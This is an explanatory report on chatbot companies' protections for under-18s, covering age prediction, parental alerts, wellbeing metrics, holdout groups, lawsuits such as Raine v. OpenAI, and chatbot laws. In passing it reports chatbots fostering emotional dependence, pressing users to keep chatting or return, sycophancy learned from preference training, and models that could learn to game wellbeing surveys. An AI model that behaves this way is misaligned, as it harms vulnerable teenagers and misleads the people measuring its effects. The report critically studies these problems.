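Random assignment would show how chatbot use affects young people's contact with others and their wellbeing, but not whether the change in contact causes the change in wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues had to infer that link from a correlation. To test it, researchers could offer a random half of the people who stop chatting a weekly activity with others their age, such as a climbing class or a band. If only that half becomes happier, giving up the chatbot is not enough, and these young people had lacked a place to spend time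 with others.

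## What companies have changed for under-18s, and what they measure

Since late 2025 most of the large chatbot companies have tightened their rules for minors without waiting for such studies, partly because of lawsuits and new laws. A rule may limit what the chatbot says, limit how much a young person can use it, or change what the company counts as success. If a rule limits only what the chatbot says, a team that still has to raise return visits will look for ways to do so that the rule allows.

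### The rules at seven companies

| Company | Rule for minors | What the rule limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teen mode in ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17, since August 2026 | Content, and use through break reminders and optional Quiet Hours |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat under 18, since 25 November 2025 | Use |
| Meta | No AI characters for teenagers until a version with parental controls is ready (announced January 2026) | Use of characters, but not of the Meta AI assistant |
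| Google | Gemini with content filters for teenagers, and for under-13s if a parent allows it | Content |
| xAI | Grok from age 13 with a parent's permission, and an optional Kids Mode | Content |
| Snap | My AI from age 13, though parents can stop it from replying | Content, and use if a parent acts |
| Anthropic | Claude for adults only | Use |

None of these rules changes how a company measures success, though OpenAI's come closest. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models behave, also forbids first-person sexual or violent role-play with minors, even if it is not graphic. But these rules only govern what ChatGPT writes, so OpenAI could follow all of them and still judge the teen mode by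 how many teenagers open it each day.

Character.AI went further and took its main product, open-ended chat, away from minors. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then removed it and offered guided interactive fiction instead. Minors held about a tenth of its American accounts, so most of its audience was unaffected. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes the company's age enforcement as weak because a child could easily sign up with a false age. The company is now bankrupt, and the buyer of its app will decide whether to keep the rule.

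Snap and several of OpenAI's controls leave the decision to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls do little for most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Wilkins's *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to wider limits on how minors use its social networks.

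Google has said that Gemini has protections against creating the illusion of a real relationship, according to *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens*. By contrast, Common Sense Media's testers reported in January 2026 that xAI's Grok rewarded streaks of use with new clothes for its animated companions and sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rates Meta AI and Grok an unacceptable risk for young people, Gemini with teen protections a high risk, and Claude a moderate risk. These ratings reflect how severe and how likely the harms were in the institute's tests. They do not measure how much young people use each product or how they fare afterwards.

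### Guessing who is under 18

Most of these rules depend on knowing a user's age. Since January 2026 OpenAI has used software to predict it from the age the user stated, how old the account is, the times of day they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. If the software predicts that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teen mode.

If the software classifies a minor as an adult, the minor doesn't get the protections and may see ads. Adults misclassified as minors lose some features until they prove their age to an outside verification company. This is most likely to happen to students aged 18 or 19, because their questions about coursework and exams are much like those of 17-year-olds.

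The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. In an invented example where 5 million of 100 million accounts registered to adults belong to minors, that error rate would leave about 600,000 minors' accounts classified as adult.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults put in teen mode | Share of flagged accounts that belong to adults |
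|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 0.6 million | 4.75 million | 52% |
| Misses 4% of minors, flags 12% of adults | 0.2 million | 11.4 million | 70% |

With the stricter setting, the company protects another 400,000 minors and wrongly restricts 6.65 million more adults. Those adults will complain, and they will stop seeing ads. Most of the minors that the looser setting misses won't complain, since many lied about their age to get the adult version. Without outside pressure, a company therefore has a reason to choose the looser setting.

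Altman promised in September 2025 that OpenAI would treat doubtful cases as under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen mode. A handful of accounts cannot provide an error rate, and adults imitating children may use ChatGPT at unusual times or in unusual ways, but the stated ages alone were clear reason to treat those users as under 18.

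Estimating age from photographs would not solve the problem, because the software is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 25-year-old but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's first modern test of such software, published in 2024, the best program was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of pictures. Checking official documents is more accurate, but users have to trust a company with their identity, and many teenagers don't have any.

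### Alerts, breaks and friendship in the teen mode

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if ChatGPT detects a serious risk. To find out what triggers these alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

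OpenAI responded that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute said that some of its test accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, so the test gives the clearest evidence about newly linked accounts. Accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts. The two before the teen mode's launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Brinsa mentions another test in which two of four linked parent accounts got no warning.

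Alerting parents after every dark remark would also be a mistake. One of the invented teenagers wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Parents who receive many false alarms may also stop reading them. But under the present system, a parent who has linked the accounts may mistake silence for a sign that nothing is wrong.

The institute's results on crisis support were mixed. When a message called for outside help, 33% of replies named a hotline before the launch and 23% did after it. The share that pointed to any hotline, professional or medical service fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

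OpenAI's limits on use worked less well than its announcement suggests. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that a reminder to take a break should appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours. In nearly 2,000 prompts, the institute's testers saw two reminders, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts, spread over several chats, triggered none. If the software measures the length of each chat, a teenager who opens a new chat for every subject may never see a reminder. Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT shuts down, worked unless the teenager changed the time zone on her device.

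The rules on emotional dependence made little visible difference. The institute asked ChatGPT 168 questions about friendship, feelings and growing up before and after the launch, and most of the answers were effectively the same. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times that she didn't have to stop. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

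Fewer closing questions do not necessarily mean less pressure to keep talking. The share of crisis replies that ended with a question fell from 28% to 2%, but many of the questions had been useful, such as whether the user felt faint after vomiting. Meanwhile, ChatGPT still ended such replies with offers to continue the conversation.

OpenAI also still learns from what teenagers like. It can use their chats to train its models unless they or their parents opt out. While a tester was describing four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT showed two replies and asked which she preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store. Employees linked GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on users' comparisons between replies. The use of these comparisons in the teen mode suggests that teenagers' immediate preferences still influence how OpenAI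 improves the model, although nobody outside the company knows how much.

### What OpenAI tests for

With the teen mode, OpenAI began publishing results for under-18s in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI describes these evaluations as challenging cases of sensitive content, and lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content as the areas covered. The list omits emotional dependence, although in the same announcement OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to encourage it.

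OpenAI tests for dependence in users in general. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which came to about 1.2 million people. It said that 97% of its newest model's replies in difficult conversations of this kind met its standard, compared with 50% for the previous version. It also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models.

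Those figures were not for teenagers, and a high score would show only that the model writes acceptable replies. A 15-year-old could receive only acceptable replies for three hours every evening and still stop seeing her friends, and no test of individual replies would reveal it.

### What users lose when a companion disappears

Taking a product away from young people who already rely on it can also harm them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company removed or altered an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban on minors. Safety or outside rules were a reason for half of these changes.

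For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify each one for signs of distress, and used forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider trends. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 2% of posts had previously expressed suicidal thoughts, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. Stress then declined at an estimated rate that would have erased the increase in about two weeks.

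How a company made the change seemed to matter. Relative to their level before the change, the odds of a lonely post were an estimated 49% higher when the company offered no practical help than when it offered some, such as a way to export conversations or a period of continued access. Suicidal language rose more when the change took away something that had sustained the relationship. But the researchers found no clear difference for changes that affected children or other vulnerable users, perhaps because there were so few of them.

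These results describe forums rather than individuals. Unhappy users may post more after a change while contented ones stay quiet, and a classifier can mistake grief over a character for a wish to die. The researchers also generally chose changes that had already provoked complaints. Their study is good evidence that communities became more distressed for a while, but it cannot show whether a 15-year-old who lost a companion was better or worse off six months later.

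*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, whose users wavered between seeing it as obsolete technology, a break-up and a death. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before an interaction with an AI ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice, which was better than the sudden removals in the study but may still have been short for someone who used the app every day to cope.

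Posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* show what some users thought they had lost. One user, still a minor, wrote that they could no longer use an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Others said that teenagers mostly used such apps for comfort and creativity, and asked for limits on sexual content instead of a complete ban. Another user stopped using a platform rather than let it check their face.

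The ban also ended creative work that had little to do with dependence. Teenagers on Character.AI's Discord server had written long sagas and invented versions of themselves. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a comparison of posts by parents and teenagers, describes one user who wrote stories and asked Character.AI for feedback, and another who discovered a love of role-playing there. A general-purpose assistant can still comment on a story, but it is a poorer substitute for a cast of characters that a teenager has developed over a year, and guided fiction gives the teenager less control over the plot.

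A company could reduce these losses by letting users export their stories before it closes their accounts, cutting back chat gradually, and pointing users who are struggling to a person they can talk to. It could also keep allowing collaborative fiction while blocking characters that address the user as a partner, though users would test that boundary and the company would have to enforce it.

### Measures that could replace engagement

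*Position*, a paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues on optimising chatbots for wellbeing, proposes that companies offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate on long-term results. Users would choose this mode, and could ask the chatbot to do a task, think through a problem with them or challenge them like a coach. The company would have to disclose what it optimises each mode for.

The paper's example is a user who keeps asking whether someone who is slow to reply is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, but hearing it for weeks may keep her from accepting that the relationship is over. A rater who sees one reply at a time cannot penalise this repetition, so the company also needs evidence gathered later.

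The most direct way to measure how a conversation affected a user's wellbeing is to survey the user some weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest combining established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with questions about the particular decision the user discussed. The company must also survey people who have stopped using the product. Suppose nine users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and one, whom the chatbot has made miserable, gives a rating of 2. The average is 6.5. If the miserable user quits and the company surveys only those who remain, the average rises to 7.

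The comparison that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, between the time users wanted to spend and the time they spent, is cheaper to make. An app could ask a teenager on Sunday how long she wants to spend on it each day that week, then record

overrun = minutes used − minutes she wanted, or zero if she stayed within her limit.

Overrun is the time a user spends beyond what she planned, so if she planned 30 minutes and used 50, the overrun is 20. A new version that raises her use from 30 to 50 minutes looks like a success when measured by time spent. Measured by overrun, it still looks like a success if she had planned on 50 minutes, but not if she had planned on 30. Overrun suits problems of self-control, which voluntary time limits reduced in the social media experiments. It would miss a lonely user who plans to spend four hours a night with an AI companion and does.

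To help find that user, a company could ask about her contact with other people, such as how many days in the past week she spent time with friends outside school, or whether she told anyone about a problem she had discussed with the chatbot. Some users may see fewer people for good reasons, such as exams or a move to a new town. These reasons should be equally common in randomly chosen groups, so a company can still compare averages between two versions of its product.

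Benchmarks test a model before anyone uses it. INTIMA, which Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite published in 2025, uses 368 prompts based on what people write to AI companions, and scores whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. All the tested models encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. HumaneBench, from the same year, uses 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when instructed to disregard the user's wellbeing. That is a concern for companion apps, whose developers write their own instructions for models they buy from other companies.

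A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts what happens to people. In Kirk's trial, warmer chatbots made users sadder to say goodbye, but average emotional health did not change. Developers would need similar trials to learn which replies affect wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals. The one that takes the fewest resources is a score for features of single replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side, though researchers would still have to check these features against real outcomes. Training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out takes more resources, and comparing whole conversations by whether people later regretted them takes the most.

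### Holdout groups

Even a company that surveys its users will miss harm that builds up from many small changes. Suppose it releases 20 changes in six months, and each lowers teenagers' wellbeing by 0.005 SD. An A/B test of a single change would need about 630,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 20 changes together lower wellbeing by 0.1 SD, and a test of all 20 together would need only about 1,600 answers in each group.

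A holdout group makes that comparison possible. The company randomly chooses, say, 1% of teenage accounts. For six months, it withholds from them every change meant to increase use but still gives them all safety improvements. It then sends the same questionnaire to that group and to a sample of everyone else. With 10 million teenage users, the holdout would contain 100,000 accounts. If one in ten answered, the company could detect a difference of about 0.04 SD, which is smaller than the effect of leaving Facebook.

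Long comparisons can also show that a company's interests and its users' are closer than they seem. In 2022 Meta's analysts described an experiment in which some Facebook users received far fewer notifications. These users visited less at first, but in the long run they were more satisfied and used the app more. A team that looked only at the first weeks would have concluded that the extra notifications were worth sending.

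### Privacy, paternalism and gaming

All this would mean asking teenagers about loneliness and friendship, and their sensitive answers could leak or end up in advertising profiles. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies now optimise instead for measures such as engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives but which nobody audits. The reply is fair, but given how these companies have handled teenagers' chats, parents have reason to want more than a promise that the data will be protected.

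A statistical method from the 1960s can help, because the company needs only averages. Suppose the app asks whether a teenager felt lonely on most days last week. Her phone then flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends her true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. If L is the true share of lonely users, then

share of "yes" answers = L/2 + 1/4.

If 40% of the answers are "yes", L is 30%. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" whether that girl is lonely, since the phone may have chosen it. The company needs more than four times as many answers for the same precision, but a service with millions of users can collect them.

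Paternalism is a harder objection. A company that trains a chatbot to improve people's lives has to decide what a better life is, and the chatbot may nag a shy 17-year-old to go out when she is happy reading. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode, see why the chatbot disagrees and be able to overrule it, though they concede that defaults and labels still steer people. A company that trains for return visits is also judging what matters, and users never see that judgement.

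However, the teenagers who most need a more challenging mode may be the least likely to turn it on. In 80 trials with Study mode off, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT showed its homework reminder 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time. A company could instead turn such a mode on by default for minors.

Measures of wellbeing can also become less reliable once companies optimize for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a company trained its chatbot to raise survey scores, the chatbot might learn to cheer users up just before a survey, or to persuade them that it was helping. Some users in the Replika trial credited the companion with social benefits that did not show up in a separate questionnaire. Stated time limits are just as easy to game, because an app that suggests a limit of three hours a day will record very few overruns.

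The company can make the survey harder to game by keeping it separate from the system it trains. The chatbot should have no information about who will get a questionnaire or when, and an outside body could choose the questions and hold the answers. It also helps to use wellbeing as grounds for rejecting changes instead of as a training target. Engineers would keep improving accuracy, speed and even retention, but the company would withhold or withdraw a change if teenagers in the holdout group were better off without it. This also weakens the charge of paternalism, since nobody is training the chatbot to make users live differently.

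A veto works only if managers use it, and OpenAI's managers released the April 2025 update despite their testers' doubts. A company that drops a popular feature because of a poor survey result may lose teenagers to a rival that ran no survey, so it has little reason to run one unless its rivals must too.

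## How lawsuits and laws change the companies' incentives

A law can require rival companies to take the same precaution at once, and it can make harm expensive. The formula for one user's monthly margin then gains a term:

monthly margin = S + (a − c) × h − L.

L is the company's expected legal cost from that user, including damages and fines. A company's response depends on what raises L. If L rises with hours of chat, long conversations become less profitable. If L is high for every minor regardless of how long they chat, excluding minors may be the cheapest option. If L comes almost entirely from suicides, a company will work on detecting crises and has little reason to change anything else.

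Lawsuits tend to make companies pay for less harm than they cause. Suppose a feature earns $20 million a year and causes ten serious injuries, each worth $6 million in damages. A company that had to pay all ten victims would owe $60 million, lose $40 million and drop the feature. If only two victims win, the company pays $12 million, still makes $8 million and keeps the feature. Smaller harms, such as a girl seeing her friends a little less often, rarely reach court because few lawyers would take the case.

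Liability can also discourage research. If a company surveys its teenage users and finds harm, plaintiffs can use the results as evidence that the company knew about it. Managers therefore have a legal reason to avoid wellbeing surveys unless a law requires them.

### Suing over the design

American law strongly protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online companies from liability for what other people post. Families who sue therefore argue that a product's design is defective. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a defect caused the injury but, unlike in a negligence claim, does not have to show that the company was careless.

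A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a chatbot's reply is harder to classify because it is made of words and also results from how the company chose to train the chatbot.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product that made him dependent on it. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's defence, in which the company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games and argued that product liability law does not cover services or ideas.

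In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. According to the National Law Review, she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

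Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, emphasises that Google and the founders also had to remain in the case. This matters for incentives because Google's 2024 deal paid early shareholders, while the company that kept the app later went bankrupt. If only the company is liable, its founders and investors can profit from a risky product and leave too little money to compensate the people it hurt.

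The parties in Garcia announced a settlement in January 2026, along with settlements of similar cases from Colorado, New York and Texas. The Garcia terms are confidential, and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, his parents accuse the company of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged.

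OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argues the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back several years. A jury would have to judge whether he would have lived if the design had been safer, which can't be determined from the average effects found in surveys and experiments.

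OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product. Another article in the National Law Review says this argument would be decisive if the court accepted it. Accepting it would threaten the strict liability claims, but the negligence claims might survive, since a service provider can also be careless.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still waiting for a verdict. One judge will rule on questions the cases share, so one decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could change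 OpenAI's expected costs in all of them.

These cases may make long conversations, as well as mishandled crises, more expensive for companies. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If courts hold it responsible for such failures, an extra hour of chat with a distressed user adds legal risk as well as computing costs.

### The states' lawsuits

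State attorneys general can sue over misleading or unfair business practices without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

| State | Defendant | Filed | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character.AI and its founders | January 2026 | The company put engagement and growth ahead of children's safety |
| Pennsylvania | Character.AI | May 2026 | A character called Emilie posed as a psychiatrist |
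| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 2026 | OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's clinical expertise and accuracy |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | October 2026 | OpenAI made false claims about safety |

JCOTS's August review reported no ruling in the first three cases, and the other eight are less than two months old. A win for Pennsylvania could stop characters from claiming to be doctors without changing how long people talk to them.

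The October suits address the engagement incentive more directly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. But the main charge is that OpenAI falsely called its products safe, which the company could partly address by changing its advertising.

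The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) challenges the product's design. It alleges that minors can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that the interactive stories offered to them include explicit relationships and violence. The company is in bankruptcy, which does not normally stop a state from seeking an order to protect the public, but Kentucky would have to join the other creditors to collect any money. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general are concerned that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

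### The social media verdicts and Meta's settlement

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming a woman, aged 20, who said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

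The woman's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay rather than other users' posts. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the companies' Section 230 defence before the trial. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child exploitation and misleading safety claims.

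The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can accept an argument about engagement features, though the appeals court could still overturn the verdict. Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than social networks, because chatbot companies' own models write the replies. But chatbot companies may have a stronger free-speech defence when a plaintiff objects to a chatbot's words rather than a feature like autoplay.

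On 26 August, Meta settled with most of the states, admitting no wrongdoing but agreeing to change its products. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes limits on teenagers' daily time, night-time access and notifications on Instagram and Facebook. Within a year, Meta must also distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff.

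The guaranteed payment is $12 billion, equal to about four weeks of Meta's revenue in 2024. Roughly another $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta must also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. This condition reduces the risk that Meta will lose teenagers to those rivals.

The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, and the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never learn whether the limits work. By settling days into the trial, Meta also avoided testimony that could have revealed more about how it measures success.

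### What American chatbot laws regulate

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. Ten of the 16 that became law contain specific provisions for minors. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety, which helps explain the focus on minors. Because of that focus, many of the new protections end when a user turns 18.

| Measure | Status | Main duties | What it reaches |
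|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts; remind users that the chatbot is not human | Crises and disclosure |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm; for known minors, block sexually explicit material and suggest a break every three hours | Crises, content and, weakly, use |
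| Washington State's HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Avoid manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot | Engagement techniques |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in Congress | Check ages and keep minors off AI companions | Access |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced in Congress | Tell minors the chatbot is not human, and suggest a break after three hours | Disclosure and, weakly, use |
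| KIDS Act | Passed by the House | Do not use minors' data for targeted ads; suggest a break after three hours | Advertising income and, weakly, use |

No federal chatbot law had passed by August, and bills still pending in early January 2027 will lapse. The SAFE BOTs Act would block state laws on the same matters and order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

Break reminders are unlikely to change use much. Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day, so most would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous chat. TikTok's prompt after one hour cut teenagers' average use by only a minute and a half.

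An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and features that encourage more use. Legislators removed this requirement, and JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes to the bill. The final law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but mainly for failures of disclosure, crisis protocols or content limits. A company can therefore comply fully while still designing its product to maximise return visits.

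Washington's law regulates methods of raising engagement, including excessive praise meant to create attachment, prompts to return for companionship, and expressions of loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave. The hook from De Freitas's experiments might still fall outside a rule about guilt and loneliness.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia require companies to let all users exit without friction, which could also cover the hook. It also proposes that, by default, companies not train models on minors' chats. This would remove one way that engagement shapes product design, because a teenager's enthusiasm for a flattering reply would no longer influence the next model. But models could still learn flattery from adults.

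The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could supply evidence for better rules. In September 2025 the agency ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to minors, but it did not require them to change their products.

### Rules in Europe, Australia and China

The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulative design. Article 5 prohibits a system that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities of a natural person" due to age if it materially distorts the person's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if that is higher. The ban could cover a chatbot that pressures lonely teenagers to keep chatting, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likelihood of significant harm, and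 an extra half-hour of chat a day might not be enough.

Britain's Online Safety Act focuses mainly on content. Services that children are likely to use must have systems designed to "prevent children of any age from encountering" pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Act did not cover every chatbot that talks privately to one user, and the government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

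Australian industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion chatbot providers to prevent minors from having sexually explicit conversations or seeing material that encourages self-harm. These requirements are separate from the country's age limit for social media accounts, and they also don't regulate engagement.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid providers of humanlike chatbots to make replacing social contact or creating dependence a design goal. Companies would also have to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. The exit rule would be easier to enforce than the rule on design goals, because inspectors can test it by using the chatbot, whereas a company can call its goal "satisfaction" and still train the chatbot to keep users coming back.

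### Objections and replies

Free speech is the most serious legal obstacle to regulating chatbots in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a chatbot company can argue that a ban on romantic or clingy replies is similar to that law. JCOTS adds that users may have a right to hear what a chatbot says even if the chatbot has no right to say it. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics doubt the states could have imposed by law the concessions Meta made in its settlement.

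Legislators can reduce this risk by regulating functions instead of messages. A limit on notifications or on training with minors' chats applies whatever the chatbot says. A rule against guilt-inducing goodbyes is more exposed to the risk, because an inspector has to read the chatbot's messages to know whether the company broke it. Its defenders can answer that the rule protects a decision the user has already made to end the conversation.

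Age checks also create a privacy problem. JCOTS warns that vague age-check requirements may lead companies to collect more data about minors. It favours linking sensitive features to user accounts and making the most protective settings the default, without prescribing a way to check age. A teenager could get some protection without showing identification, but one who lied about her age could still turn on the risky features.

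Isolated teenagers may lose support if a law removes companion chatbots altogether. Character.AI's ban showed that some young users valued the app for comfort and creative work, and the GUARD Act would extend a similar ban across the industry. Supporters of the Act can reply that companies have not shown these products to be safe for minors. But limits on the techniques that keep users talking would let a lonely teenager continue using a chatbot while making it easier for her to stop. Because the evidence is mixed on whether chatbots displace human contact or compensate for a lack of it, such limits fit the evidence better than a total ban.

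Large companies can also spread fixed costs over more users. If crisis staff, age checks and audits cost $5 million a year, Character.AI would have to spend 42 cents a year per user, almost as much as it earns from each user in a month. A company with a billion users would spend half a cent per user. Lawmakers could scale reporting duties to a company's size, but exempting small companies from rules on manipulation would be harder to defend, because they can also harm children.

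### Whether the law has changed any product

Companies have changed products under legal pressure. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors on 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued the company and a day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued it. The timing suggests that the threat of liability contributed to these decisions, though bad publicity could have had the same effect.

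Both companies responded by reducing their legal risk without losing much usage. Character.AI had little usage to lose among minors, who held only about a tenth of its American accounts. OpenAI introduced controls but did not change how it measured success, and within weeks the head of ChatGPT was asking staff for 5% more daily users.

There is much less evidence about the effects of statutes. SB 243 requires a break reminder after three hours, but OpenAI promises one after 90 minutes in its teen mode, so the law does not explain OpenAI's choice of 90 minutes. The existence of a rule is also weak evidence that use has changed. After Australia set an age limit for social media, most children who had used the restricted platforms continued to use them.

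Washington's law would allow a better test. Before and after it takes effect, researchers could open accounts for invented 15-year-olds there and in a state without such a law, say goodbye a few hundred times, and measure the share of replies that press the user to stay. If the share fell only in Washington, the law would be the most likely cause. If it fell in both states, companies might have adopted one design for the whole country, but researchers would need to rule out other changes made at the same time.
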